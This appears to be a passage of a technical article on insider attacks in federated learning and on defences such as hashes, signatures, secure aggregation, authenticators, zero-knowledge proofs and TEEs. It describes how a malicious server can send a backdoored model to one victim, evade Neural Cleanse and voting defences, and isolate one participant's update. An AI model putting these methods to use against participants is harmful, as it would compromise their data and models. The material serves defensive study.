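An insider can also send a backdoored model to just one participant. *Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of competing banks that train a credit-scoring model together, where the attacker wants to harm only one of them. In the paper's attack, the server retrains the model near the end of training on pictures with four white pixels in the bottom right corner, then sends this version to the victim and the clean one to everyone else. Much of the method is for identifying the victim among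 anonymous participants, which an operator serving a few named companies would not need.

In one test on the same collection of clothes pictures, the trigger was meant to make the model label T-shirts as ankle boots. The backdoor worked on up to 94% of marked clothes pictures and up to 99% of marked digits, with almost no loss of accuracy on unmarked ones. It worked on up to 84% of marked pictures in a harder collection with 100 types of object, where the trigger varied from picture to picture.

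Two defences failed. Neural Cleanse checks whether a very small change to any picture can make the model assign it to a particular type. This backdoor affected pictures of only one type, so the tool mostly flagged the wrong types. In the other defence, all participants test the new model and vote on it, but only the victim has the altered version, so the others outvote the victim. The participants also send their votes to the server.

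### Planting a mark in an update

Participants can test whether the aggregator included their update by hiding a backdoor in it. In Qin and colleagues' scheme, one secretly chosen participant in each round trains its update to recognise a private trigger of two by two pixels, amplifies that part tenfold so that it survives the averaging, and tries the trigger on the new aggregated model. If the trigger works on at least 70% of the test pictures, the participant accepts the round. When Qin and colleagues simulated a server that left out the checking participant's update, the trigger worked on about 10% of the pictures. Later training erases the triggers, so they do not accumulate in the model.

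The participants take turns in a random order. If an insider leaves D out of every round, D finds out when its turn comes, at the latest in the fourth round. If the insider leaves D out just once, D has only a one in four chance of checking in that round. For a server that omits a tenth of the participants, Qin and colleagues calculate the chance of detection over k rounds as

1 − 0.9ᵏ

which exceeds 99.99% after 100 rounds.

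The operator must not learn the order or see the individual updates, because an insider who could read the updates might recognise the amplified one and include it only when necessary. The method therefore relies on secure aggregation. It also tests only whether the update was included. If the insider added a fake participant or a small backdoor to an otherwise honest average, D's trigger would probably still work.

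El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, look for a mark that is too strong instead of one that is missing. In the attack they describe, the server sends most participants an honest average but sends the victim an average of only its own updates. In the example above, D would get back 1.00 instead of 0.56. Over many rounds, D's model memorises D's data, and the insider can more easily tell whether a certain record was in that data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they found that the insider's score rose from 0.511 to 0.701 for handwritten digits and from 0.751 to 0.969 for medical images.

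D might notice that it got its own model back, unless the server adjusts each average using earlier rounds, which makes the returned model differ from D's even when the server cheats. El Mestari and colleagues therefore have the victim add a small secret pattern to its update. Honestly averaging many updates dilutes the pattern, but it survives if the server uses only D's update. This method exposed the attack in the first round on all five image collections when the server targeted one participant out of five. When the server targeted three out of seven together, their patterns diluted one another, and the method worked on only one collection, after eight rounds. In that case, deliberately mislabelling a few images and checking whether the aggregated model had corrected them worked better.

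El Mestari and colleagues consider omitted updates harder to detect than rewritten parameters, because omissions look like natural variation between participants. They expect rewritten parameters to fail integrity checks, but that is true only if the platform has such checks and the insider cannot get the altered parameters past them.

### Tampering with the finished model

The simplest way to alter the finished model before delivery is to edit some of its parameters. Suppose a fraud model adds up its evidence, adds a bias parameter, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. An insider who lowers the bias by 2, changing one number among perhaps millions, divides the predicted odds of fraud by about 7.4. A payment that should score 60% then scores 17%, and a bank that blocks everything above 50% lets it through. The bank might notice that the model catches less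 fraud than before, but not see why.

The insider could also resend an old version of the model, for instance by delivering the round 40 model in round 60. Every parameter in it is genuine, and it may work tolerably well, but it lacks the participants' updates since then. This could help someone who knows of a weakness that later rounds removed.

The insider can also send different versions of the model to different participants, as in the attacks by Abad et al. and El Mestari et al. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that this can defeat secure aggregation and calls for preventing such inconsistencies at their source.

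### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 formula gives 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one of the model's parameters gives a completely different code, and finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. A participant that knows the correct hash can detect any change to the model. But if the hash comes from the same server as the model, an insider can replace both.

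A *digital signature* addresses this. The aggregator signs the hash with a secret key, and the participants check the signature with a matching public key that they received earlier. Participants can also compare hashes with one another. The two methods detect different kinds of tampering:

| Tampering | Valid signature on model and round number | Participants compare hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model after signing, without the key | Detects it | Detects it unless all get the same replacement |
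| Sending an old version again | Detects it | Detects it unless all get the old version |
| Replacing the model and signing the replacement | Misses it | Detects it unless all get the same replacement |
| Sending different versions, all signed | Misses it | Detects it |
| Biasing the average before signing | Misses it | Misses it |

The signature must cover the round number as well as the model. Otherwise an insider could send the model from round 40 again in round 60, and its signature would still be valid. A participant that keeps hashes of earlier models can also recognise an exact repeat.

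A signature doesn't protect the model from an insider who can use the signing key, even if they can't copy it. Providers often keep signing keys in hardware that never releases them, but the hardware signs whatever an authorised program submits. A developer who changes the aggregator, or an administrator who can log in under its identity, can submit an altered model and get a valid signature. The provider could require two employees to approve every signature, which is practical for the finished model but much less practical for a hundred automatic rounds. The second employee would also have to recognise an altered model, which is hard because its parameters look like any others.

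Signing is still worth doing because it takes very little effort and greatly reduces the number of people who can tamper unnoticed. Participants would notice if a storage administrator with write access to the model file, or an attacker on the network, replaced it. Employees who control the aggregator or its signing key could still tamper with the model undetected.

### Comparing hashes

The four warehouses can check whether they all received the same model if each shares a 64-character hash of its copy every round. They should do this before they start training on the model or using it. They also need a channel the operator does not control, such as their own email or a telephone call. If they sent the hashes through the platform, an insider could show each warehouse the hashes it expected to see.

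Comparing hashes of the models that participants received would have immediately exposed the attacks by Abad and colleagues and El Mestari and colleagues, without secret patterns or tests for backdoors. El Mestari and colleagues assume that participants cannot communicate, which is reasonable for millions of phones but hardly for a few banks or warehouses. Comparing hashes does not work if the platform deliberately adapts the model to each participant. Participants can then compare the common model behind the adapted versions, if the platform provides it.

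*Flamingo* (2023), a protocol for secure aggregation, proposes building the comparison into the training. Participants hide their updates by adding random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Each participant uses the hash of the model it received when calculating these numbers, so they cancel only if everyone received the same model. Otherwise, the server gets nothing from the round but a meaningless sum. This requires no extra messages, but it protects only models that the participants train further. They send no updates after the last round, so they still have to compare the hashes of the finished model themselves.

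When there are too many participants to contact one another, the operator can publish the hash of every model in a *transparency log*, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. Each participant accepts a model only if its hash is the only entry for that round. To give D a different version, an insider would have to add a second entry, which the others could see, or leave the version out of the log, in which case D would reject it. If D keeps the models it receives, it can also use the log to show months later which one the operator published.

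An insider who controlled the log might try to show D a different version from the one everyone else sees. To prevent this, participants or outside monitors compare a short code that summarises the whole log, and somebody other than the operator should preferably run the log. A blockchain kept by several operators could serve the same purpose. But a log of hashes records only which model the operator released. If an insider left D out of the average before the aggregator signed the result, the biased model's hash would still be in the log and match the copies at all four warehouses.

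## Can cryptography protect the updates and prove the aggregation correct?

A transparency log shows which model the operator released, but it doesn't hide the participants' updates or show that the average is correct. Some cryptographic methods hide each update from the aggregator and others let participants check its result, but combining the two is harder.

### Hiding each update in the sum

Secure aggregation relies on random numbers that cancel out. Suppose warehouses A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a *mask*: 4 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. In each pair, the first warehouse adds the mask to its value and the second subtracts it from its own.

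| Warehouse | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 4 + (−2) | 7 |
| B | 7 | − 4 + 6 | 9 |
| C | 9 | − (−2) − 6 | 5 |

The aggregator adds the masked values 7, 9 and 5 and gets 21. The original values 5, 7 and 9 have the same sum, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. To weight the warehouses by picture count, each warehouse can multiply its value by its count before masking, and also send the masked count.

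With masks this small, the 7 that A sends would still hint at the 5. Real protocols draw masks from a huge range and let the sums wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks random. To avoid exchanging millions of masks, each pair of participants derives one short secret from public keys, and both sides expand it into the same long list of masks, as *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) explains.

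The protocol also has to cope with lost connections. If C disconnects after A and B have sent 7 and 9, the total is 16, which includes 4 left over from the masks they share with C. A and B can reveal those masks so that the aggregator can subtract the 4 and get the correct total, 12. But an insider who had already received 5 from C could pretend that C had disconnected, then add the 4 to the 5 to recover C's secret value, 9. To prevent this, each participant also adds an individual mask. The others help to remove either this mask or the shared ones, but never both for the same participant.

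An insider who controls A and B can subtract their 5 and 7 from the total of 21 and learn C's 9. If the operator keeps the list of participants and their public keys, an employee might add two invented warehouses to it instead of bribing two real ones. Companies that know each other should therefore exchange their keys directly.

Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the aggregator from announcing 25 instead of 21. Each warehouse knows only its own value, so none would notice. The insider can also leave C out by falsely reporting that it lost its connection.

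Even a correctly computed sum reveals something about the pictures. If every warehouse takes one training step, the combined update is the gradient on all their pictures together. The insider then has to apply gradient inversion to a larger batch, and can't tell from the update alone which warehouse a recovered picture came from. This is a great obstacle with thousands of phones, but with four warehouses the batch is only a few times larger, and some of the attacks described earlier work on batches of hundreds of pictures.

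### Making the other contributions zero

A malicious server can get around secure aggregation without breaking it. The server sends A and B a model in which certain neurons never activate, so the gradients of those neurons' parameters are zero. It sends C a model in which the same neurons do activate. At those positions, A and B contribute 0 and C contributes 9. The masks cancel as they should, and the server gets a sum of 9, which is C's value.

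Comparing hashes would expose this attack, because A and C received different models. But Suimon and colleagues point out that some platforms send different models on purpose, and that some attacks send everyone the same altered model. One such attack amplifies the gradients for a chosen class or feature, so that matching data dominate the sum. Another does the same for chosen keywords in text and can recover details such as credit card numbers.

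Suimon and colleagues propose to reveal the sum at a position only if at least *t* participants contributed a non-zero value there. They rely on *decryptors*, randomly chosen users who help to remove masks but don't train. A round has three additional steps:

1. Each participant lists the positions where its update is not zero. At those positions only, it adds extra masks that it shares with the decryptors.
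2. The server adds up the masked updates and forwards the lists to the decryptors.
3. The decryptors count the contributors at each position and return the extra masks only where the count reaches *t*.

Suppose *t* is 2, there is one decryptor, and only C has a non-zero value at some position. C adds an extra mask of 11 to its 9, so the server gets 20. The decryptor sees only one contributor, so it keeps the 11 secret. If the server falsely claims that A also contributed, the decryptor returns the sum of A's mask and C's, 3 + 11 = 14. Subtracting this leaves the server with 6, which is meaningless because A never added its 3. Participants who collude with the server could inflate the count, so the decryptors must raise the threshold by the number of possible colluders.

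In a simulation with 256 participants and 5 million parameters, the method added 7.6 seconds per round when the extra masks covered 10% of the parameters. Participants sent and received about a fifth more data. When the masks covered 40%, the participants' computing time rose to as much as 6.4 times that of Flamingo, the secure aggregation protocol that the method builds on.

The effect on accuracy depends on how similar the participants' data are. Suimon and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 100 participants, setting the smallest values in each update, about 95% of them, to zero. When every participant held all ten digits, the final accuracy was within 0.01 of ordinary training. When each held only two digits and the threshold was 20 or 30, accuracy fell by up to 0.05.

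If only one bank's data change certain parameters, the threshold withholds those changes. This could be a serious drawback for banks, which have the most to gain from learning about types of fraud they haven't seen.

The server also sees the lists of non-zero positions. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small threat to the data themselves but acknowledge that it may reveal properties of a dataset. The membership attack by Melis and colleagues needed little more than such a list, because it checked which words had non-zero gradients. A platform that trains on text should therefore be careful about using this method on the layer that represents words.

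### Adding encrypted numbers

*Homomorphic encryption* lets the aggregator calculate with numbers it can't read. In the Paillier scheme, the public key is n, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a number m, a participant picks a random number r and computes

c = (1 + m · n) · rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means keeping only the remainder after division by n². To add the encrypted values, the aggregator multiplies them. For the three warehouses, the product contains (1 + 5n)(1 + 7n)(1 + 9n). Multiplied out, this is 1 + 21n plus terms divisible by n², which disappear. The result is therefore an encryption of 21, and the participants, who know the primes, can decrypt it.

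If all participants share one decryption key, any of them could give it to an insider and expose everyone's updates. Some schemes avoid this by splitting the key among the participants. Designs that use Paillier encryption also run slowly, which Bottoni and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Anyone who finds the two prime factors of n can decrypt everything encrypted under that key, including updates copied months earlier. RSA encryption uses numbers of the same form, so RSA factoring records are a direct guide to Paillier's safety. In September 2026 the record rose twice in 16 days. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher set the second record by using the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs) to factor an 896-bit number. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, this took ten days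 and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

By the standard formula for this factoring method, a 1024-bit number needs about 30 times as much work, or roughly 900 GPU-years, which would take 10,000 GPUs about a month. A large cloud provider has the hardware, but one employee could hardly use that much of it unnoticed. The computation required has probably fallen since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents found a less compute-intensive way to factor such keys.

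Participants should therefore reject 1024-bit Paillier keys, especially when the operator is a cloud provider. They can check the length themselves, because they need n to encrypt their updates. Keys of 2048 bits appear much safer. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, estimated on 1 December 2026 that factoring a 2048-bit modulus would be about 35 billion times as hard as the 896-bit record. There were rumours at the time that an AI company had secretly factored one, but *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence for them.

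Many newer homomorphic schemes rely on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, instead of factoring. These problems are also under scrutiny, and a panel of 21 cryptographers has published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. Stone reports that US agencies said AI companies' findings affect "some cryptography currently in use" but saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the algorithms. A platform that will run for years should at least be able to switch to another scheme.

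### Checking the sum with authenticators

*Verifiable aggregation* lets participants detect when the aggregator announces a wrong result, such as 25 instead of 21. Bottoni and colleagues do this with *homomorphic authenticators*, which are tags that the aggregator can combine but not forge.

A simplified version shows the principle. The warehouses share a secret multiplier, 3, and have secret offsets of 2, 8 and 1. Each warehouse's tag is three times its value plus its offset, so the tags are 17, 29 and 28. The aggregator adds them up and returns the total, 74, together with the sum, 21. The warehouses then check that

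3 · 21 + (2 + 8 + 1) = 74

To pass off 25 as the sum, the aggregator would need a tag of 86, which it can't calculate without the secrets. In the real scheme, each participant signs its update with its own private key rather than a shared secret, and anyone can check the combined tag with the participants' public keys.

The participants also mask their updates, so the aggregator cannot see the individual values or change their sum undetected. If the check fails, the participants reject the round. Otherwise, they divide the sum by the number of participants and update the model themselves. The check also protects against changes after the averaging, such as a backdoor that the operator trains into the finished model, because the altered parameters would no longer match the tag.

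Leaving out a participant is harder to detect. Without C, the sum is 12 and the tags add up to 46. If A and B use only their own offsets, the check succeeds, because 3 · 12 + 2 + 8 = 46. If they include C's offset, they expect 47 and notice the omission. An operator that supplies the list of participants for the check can therefore hide the omission by reporting C as absent. The warehouses can prevent this by fixing the list in advance, but then an honest connection failure would also invalidate the round.

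Bottoni and colleagues found that a participant took 2.8 seconds to create the tags for one million parameters and 10 milliseconds to check the combined tags. The aggregator took 15 milliseconds to combine the tags of 1,000 participants. These times don't include masking. If tagging time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, tagging the 138 million parameters of VGG-16 would take about six and a half minutes per round. The tags take up only 0.28 kilobytes for each of the ten or so blocks in a participant's update.

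The scheme works with whole numbers, so participants have to round their parameters. With four decimal places, accuracy on CIFAR images was about 79%, the same as in ordinary training. With two, it fell to 10%, no better than guessing. The scheme also needs a trusted party to generate its settings before the first round, and the participants should choose someone other than the operator for this.

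### Proving that the filtering was honest

An insider who leaves out warehouse D's update can still claim that a filter discarded it as unusual. Checking only the sum doesn't reveal whether the filter really did so.

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, address this with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Each participant first scales its update to a standard length and publishes a *commitment* to every parameter:

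c = w · G + o · H

Here w is the parameter, o is a random number, and G and H are fixed public values from a mathematical group. Nobody can read w from the commitment, and the participant can't later claim to have committed to a different number. Adding the commitments to 5, 7 and 9 gives a commitment to 21, so others can check calculations on values they can't see.

The participants publish the commitments on an append-only bulletin board and send the updates to the aggregator. The aggregator adds the updates together, measures how closely the direction of each one matches that of the total, drops those below a public threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes proofs that it did each step correctly. The proofs don't reveal which updates it dropped, or how many.

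This catches an omitted participant if the board is complete and the round has a clear deadline. The checkers themselves take the list of commitments from the board, so a proof that ignores D's commitment fails. Each participant also signs its commitments together with the round number, which stops an insider from reusing an old update.

For one million parameters and 100 participants, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that producing the proofs takes 147 seconds and checking them takes 86 seconds. With 1,000 participants, the estimates rise to 30 minutes for producing and 14 minutes for checking. Checking time grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, so for VGG-16 with 100 participants it would exceed three hours per round. This may be acceptable for hospitals that train a model over months, but not for a bank that updates its fraud model every day.

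It is practical for the aggregator to prove that it followed a filtering rule only if the rule is fairly simple. Even so, the filter worked well in tests with 20 or 30 participants, up to 40% of them malicious. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points across six kinds of attack and three datasets, compared with 1.8 for the group's earlier filter, which is impractical to prove.

An honest aggregator may still exclude D because D's bags make its update look unusual. In one variant, the threshold is the average similarity, and Lesaignoux and colleagues note that this could exclude up to half of the participants even when all of them are honest. They describe an extra test that can keep everyone in. Without it, D might be excluded repeatedly and never find out, because the proofs hide the decision from D as well.

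The aggregator receives every update in readable form, which is the more serious drawback for the warehouses. The proofs make it very hard for an insider to bias the model, but they don't stop the same person from copying the updates and reconstructing pictures from them.

### Is the thousandfold speedup real?

The planted triggers of Qin and colleagues take much less computing time than LightVeriFL, a cryptographic scheme from 2024. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, planting and checking a trigger took 1.03 seconds per round, while LightVeriFL took 1,934 seconds, almost 1,900 times as long. On the much smaller ResNet-20, the triggers were 99 times as fast as LightVeriFL.

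The triggers are faster, but how much faster depends on the method they are compared with. At 2.8 seconds per million parameters, the authenticators of Bottoni and colleagues would need about 31 seconds for ResNet-18. That is 30 times as long as the triggers take, though the comparison is across different hardware and leaves out the time needed for masking. LightVeriFL and the authenticators verify the whole sum in every round, while a trigger only tests whether the aggregator included one participant's update.

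| | Authenticators | Zero-knowledge proofs | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 2.8 s to tag, 15 ms to combine, 10 ms to check | 147 s to prove, 86 s to check (estimates) | 1.03 s |
| Parameters | 1 million | 1 million | About 11 million |
| Participants | 1,000 when combining tags | 100 | Not stated |
| Catches an omitted participant | If the operator doesn't control the list | If the bulletin board is complete | By chance, over many rounds |
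| Catches a false sum | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Hides updates from the operator | Yes, with masks | No | Only with secure aggregation |

If the server omits a tenth of the participants in every round, Qin and colleagues' formula gives an 88% chance of detection after 20 rounds. An insider who needs to omit a bank only once, in the last round, has a good chance of escaping detection. For a few companies with models of ordinary size, authenticators seem the better choice because they check the entire sum and take only half a minute per round. Triggers make more sense for very large models, or as an extra test on a platform that offers no cryptographic check.

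### Adding noise

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but the sum and the finished model can still reveal individual records. Participants can limit this with differential privacy. For each batch of B records, a participant shrinks any gradient longer than a maximum length M and adds random noise:

update = (1/B) · (sum of the shortened gradients + noise)

Shortening the gradients limits how far one record can move the update, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The spread of the noise is proportional to M. Because the formula divides the noise by B, the same noise distorts the update less in a large batch. A small warehouse therefore loses more accuracy than a large one for the same protection.

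In the fraud trial by NVIDIA and its partners, the shared model scored somewhat worse with a weak privacy guarantee and much worse with a strong one. Detection of rare types of fraud probably suffers most, because few records show the pattern and the noise can easily hide it.

Secure aggregation can reduce the noise needed. Suppose four warehouses want noise with a spread of 10 on their sum. If the operator sees only the sum, each warehouse can add noise with a spread of 5, because the squares of independent spreads add, giving √(4 · 5²) = 10. If the operator sees every update, each warehouse must add noise with the full spread of 10, and the sum has a spread of 20. The saving grows with the number of participants, but it disappears if the others collude with the operator, because they can subtract their own noise.

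Participants may also want to hide facts about their whole dataset, such as a warehouse's product mix. This requires limiting the length of the entire update to M and adding noise on the same scale. For a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of M on each parameter has a total length of about 1,000 M. The sum of four warehouses' updates has a length of at most 4 M, so the noise would hide almost all of it. With millions of phones, the sum can be much longer than the noise, but a few companies can't realistically get this protection.

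Noise does not stop an aggregator from omitting updates or announcing a false sum. A participant can combine noise with authenticators by adding the noise first and then tagging the result.

### Hiding updates or screening them

The better participants hide their updates from the operator, the harder it is to catch a dishonest participant. In the earlier example, warehouse D pushed up the average by submitting 4.40. An honest aggregator that sees every update could easily spot that value, but under secure aggregation it sees only the total.

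*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) divides most screening methods into two groups. Some measure how far an update is from a reference, such as the other participants' updates. Others test how the model behaves once it includes the update. Both need access to each update, or at least to a trustworthy measurement of it.

Cryptography allows some checks on hidden updates. In the RoFL system, each participant proves that the length of its update is below a limit set by the server. A limit of 1 would block D's 4.40 without revealing the value. But Bottoni and colleagues warn that such proofs take considerable computing power. More elaborate screening is harder still, because sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes a lot of computation.

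A careful attacker can also do harm while staying within a limit on length. Raynal and Troncoso argue that this weakness affects every method based on distance. For participants to learn something new from one another, the filter must accept updates that differ from what they already have, and a malicious update can differ by just as much. Testing the model's behaviour is also limited because it requires relevant examples. A bank that has never seen a certain type of fraud has no examples with which to judge an update about it, while a bank with enough examples to judge the update well has little to learn from it.

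This argument is consistent with the good results of Lesaignoux and colleagues, whose filter withstood six known attacks, most of which aimed to make the whole model worse. An attacker who knows the filter and wants only a small backdoor is harder to stop. Screening is still useful against crude sabotage and faulty data, but participants give up a lot of privacy if they reveal every update to allow it.

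The checks can also interfere with each other. A participant who plants a trigger to test the aggregator amplifies part of its update tenfold. A dishonest participant might do the same to insert a backdoor, so a strict filter could reject the test update.

For a few banks or warehouses with contracts between them, hiding the updates and verifying the sum is probably the better choice. They know who is taking part, and can add a proof of each update's length to guard against the crudest sabotage. A platform open to thousands of strangers has more reason to screen updates, and may have to let the aggregator see them. Some designs try to screen updates while keeping them hidden, by comparing them across several servers or inside protected hardware. According to Lesaignoux and colleagues, these designs rarely address an aggregator that actively manipulates the filtered result.

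## Can protected hardware keep the operator out of the computation?

An aggregator can screen updates easily if it can read them, but on an ordinary machine an insider can then read them too. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is meant to let the aggregator read the updates without exposing them to the insider. It is a hardware-protected area in which a program works on readable data while the machine's administrators see only encrypted data.

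Recent server processors from AMD and Intel can protect a whole virtual machine in this way. AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, and both training systems described below run on it.

### How a TEE shuts out an administrator

Each protected virtual machine has its own encryption key. As Asad and colleagues explain, a small security processor on the chip generates the key and passes it to the memory controller, which moves data between the chip and the memory. The controller encrypts everything that leaves the chip and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never has the key, so an administrator who copies the aggregator's memory gets only scrambled data.

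Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering, because the hypervisor still decides where the virtual machine's data are stored in physical memory. If the aggregator overwrites the round 40 model with the round 41 model, an administrator who had copied the encrypted data after round 40 could put them back. The chip would decrypt them correctly, and the aggregator would continue with the old model.

SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table with one entry for every four-kilobyte page of memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where the page should appear, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The chip blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to the aggregator. An administrator could reassign the page first, but then the page is no longer marked as accepted. The next time the aggregator uses the page, the chip reports a fault, and the virtual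 machine should shut down.

None of this would help if an insider could choose the program. While the virtual machine starts, the security processor calculates a *measurement*, which is a hash of what it loads, page by page:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the page, its address, its type and permissions)

The final measurement changes if a single byte changes or if the same pages are loaded in a different order. A developer who adds a line that sets a warehouse's picture count to zero therefore changes the measurement.

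The program can then request an *attestation*, a signed report of about one kilobyte that contains the measurement and 64 bytes of the program's choice. The signing key comes from secrets that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacturing. The program can generate a pair of keys and put the hash of the public one in the 64 bytes. A warehouse that receives the report and the public key checks that:

- the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip with recent enough firmware
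- the measurement is the expected one
- debugging, which would open the virtual machine to the host, is switched off
- the public key matches the hash in the report.

The warehouse then encrypts its update with that public key. The private key exists only inside the TEE, so the operator's staff can store and forward the update but can't read it.

Participants can also hand over keys to data they have already uploaded. In a design that Zhang and colleagues described in 2021, several companies store encrypted data on an untrusted cloud, check that one TEE contains the code they agreed on, and then send it their keys. TEEs had much less protected memory then. The largest machine in the Microsoft cloud series that Zhang and colleagues tested had 168 megabytes, less than a third of what VGG-16's parameters take up, and programs that needed more slowed down sharply. Protecting whole virtual machines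 largely removes this limit.

A TEE affects each of the access paths at the operator differently:

| Access path | What an insider can still do |
|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Stop or delay the program, and observe its timing |
| Storage and backups | Delete encrypted files or put back old ones |
| Encryption keys | Little, if the keys exist only inside TEEs |
| Aggregator code and releases | Run a changed program only if whoever checks the measurement accepts it |
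| Logs and support tools | Read whatever the program writes out unencrypted |
| Physical machine | Attack the running hardware with special equipment |

### What attestation does not show

A valid attestation shows which program started, but not whether the program is sound. If a developer hid a flaw in the version the participants approved, the attestation will still be valid. Asad and colleagues also point out that the measurement excludes anything the virtual machine loads after it has started. If the aggregator reads the warehouses' picture counts from a file, an insider can edit the file without changing the measurement.

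Even a carefully built product can have flaws. Meta runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside AMD and Nvidia TEEs so that Meta itself cannot read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in this system, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. Meta addressed all of them before release, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026).

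Someone therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and calculate the expected measurement. The build must produce the same bytes every time, because even a timestamp left in the program changes the measurement. The warehouses could pay one outside firm to do this for all of them. With SEV-SNP, the firm can also sign the measurements it approves, and the attestation then shows whose key signed the program's measurement. The warehouses then need to recognise only the firm's key, rather than update a list of measurements with every release.

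Attestation also doesn't rule out *side channels*, which reveal information through a program's behaviour. The protected virtual machine shares parts of the chip with the hypervisor, so an administrator may learn something from how long a step takes or which pages of memory it uses. Physical attacks and flaws in the chip's firmware can undermine the attestation itself.

### How Google trains keyboard models in TEEs

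*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The design goes back to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024).

1. An engineer writes the training program. Google puts it into an *access policy*, together with the hashes of the software that may run it, and publishes the policy in a transparency log.
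2. A *key service*, which itself runs in a group of TEEs, generates a public key with an expiry date and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. A phone downloads the public key and the policy, and checks that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software. It then encrypts its training data, binds them to the policy and uploads them to ordinary storage.
4. Once enough data have arrived, the operator starts the training program in a TEE. The key service compares the program's attestation with the policy and releases the decryption keys only if they match.
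5. The main TEE checks the attestations of other TEEs and shares the work with them.
6. The program trains the model, adds noise to achieve differential privacy, and releases the result unencrypted.

The phone checks only the key service, which later checks everything else. Training can therefore start days after the phone has disconnected.

An independent non-profit runs the log. Because phones reject any policy that isn't in it, Google can't secretly give one person's phone a weaker policy than everyone else's. Outsiders can read the training program in the log and rebuild the other software from its published source code. The operator can keep some settings private by loading them when training starts, so auditors have to check that the program protects the data whatever those settings are.

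The noise protects people only if the operator can't keep repeating the calculation. Averaging 100 runs of the same round, each with fresh noise, would make the noise ten times smaller. The key service therefore records what each program has released. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state it saved after round 200 or any later round, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the round 200 model again with different noise.

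Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) used the same key service to produce usage statistics, and they explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* why an operator can't simply erase this record. The service stores the record with the decryption keys, so restarting it to clear the record would also destroy the keys and make the uploaded data unreadable.

### Uploading the data again

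In this system, the phones upload their raw training data, which is the arrangement that looked riskier at the outset. This isn't federated learning by the original definition. In 2024, Google's researchers proposed a broader definition, under which data may leave the device as long as participants keep control over the data and over which programs may use them.

The new system performed considerably better than the earlier one, in which phones calculated the updates themselves. The first row of the table is for a Japanese language model and the other rows are for an English one.

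| | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | From 8.5 million devices over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads, collected in about six days |
| Privacy budget | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | Two months | Three weeks |

The privacy budget applies to one device and uses a measure called zCDP, for which smaller again means stronger. A budget of ρ can be converted to the more familiar ε with

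ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

where δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is one in 100 million, the budgets correspond to an ε of about 7.5 for the earlier system and 4.2 for the new one. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same.

The improvement comes mostly from having all the data available before training starts. In the earlier system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point while the Japanese model was being trained. Of these, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. In the new system, a phone only has to prepare and upload its data, which rarely fails.

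The program can also space out its use of each upload. For the English model, it had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could run for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any. Over 5,000 rounds it used each device's data at most three times, while the earlier system used some devices' data up to eight times. With fewer repetitions, the program needs less noise for the same protection. Four warehouses that take part in every round would benefit from this scheduling only if they wanted to protect individual pictures rather than whole datasets.

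So far, the models have had at most 10 million parameters, while VGG-16 has almost 14 times as many. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs inside the protected area. Cheu and colleagues were adding one such GPU, Nvidia's H100, to their system in 2025.

### Is it safe to rely on the hardware?

Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy guarantees hold as long as either the TEE hardware works as promised or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. An attacker would therefore need both a flaw in the hardware and somebody at the operator to exploit it. The argument is strong when the attacker is an outsider, who has to obtain both, but much weaker when the attacker is an insider, who needs only the hardware flaw.

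The earlier system used secure aggregation, which doesn't depend on any chip at the operator. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a service that combines cryptographic aggregation with TEEs to reduce the trust users must place in any one party. However, this service produces statistics and doesn't train models.

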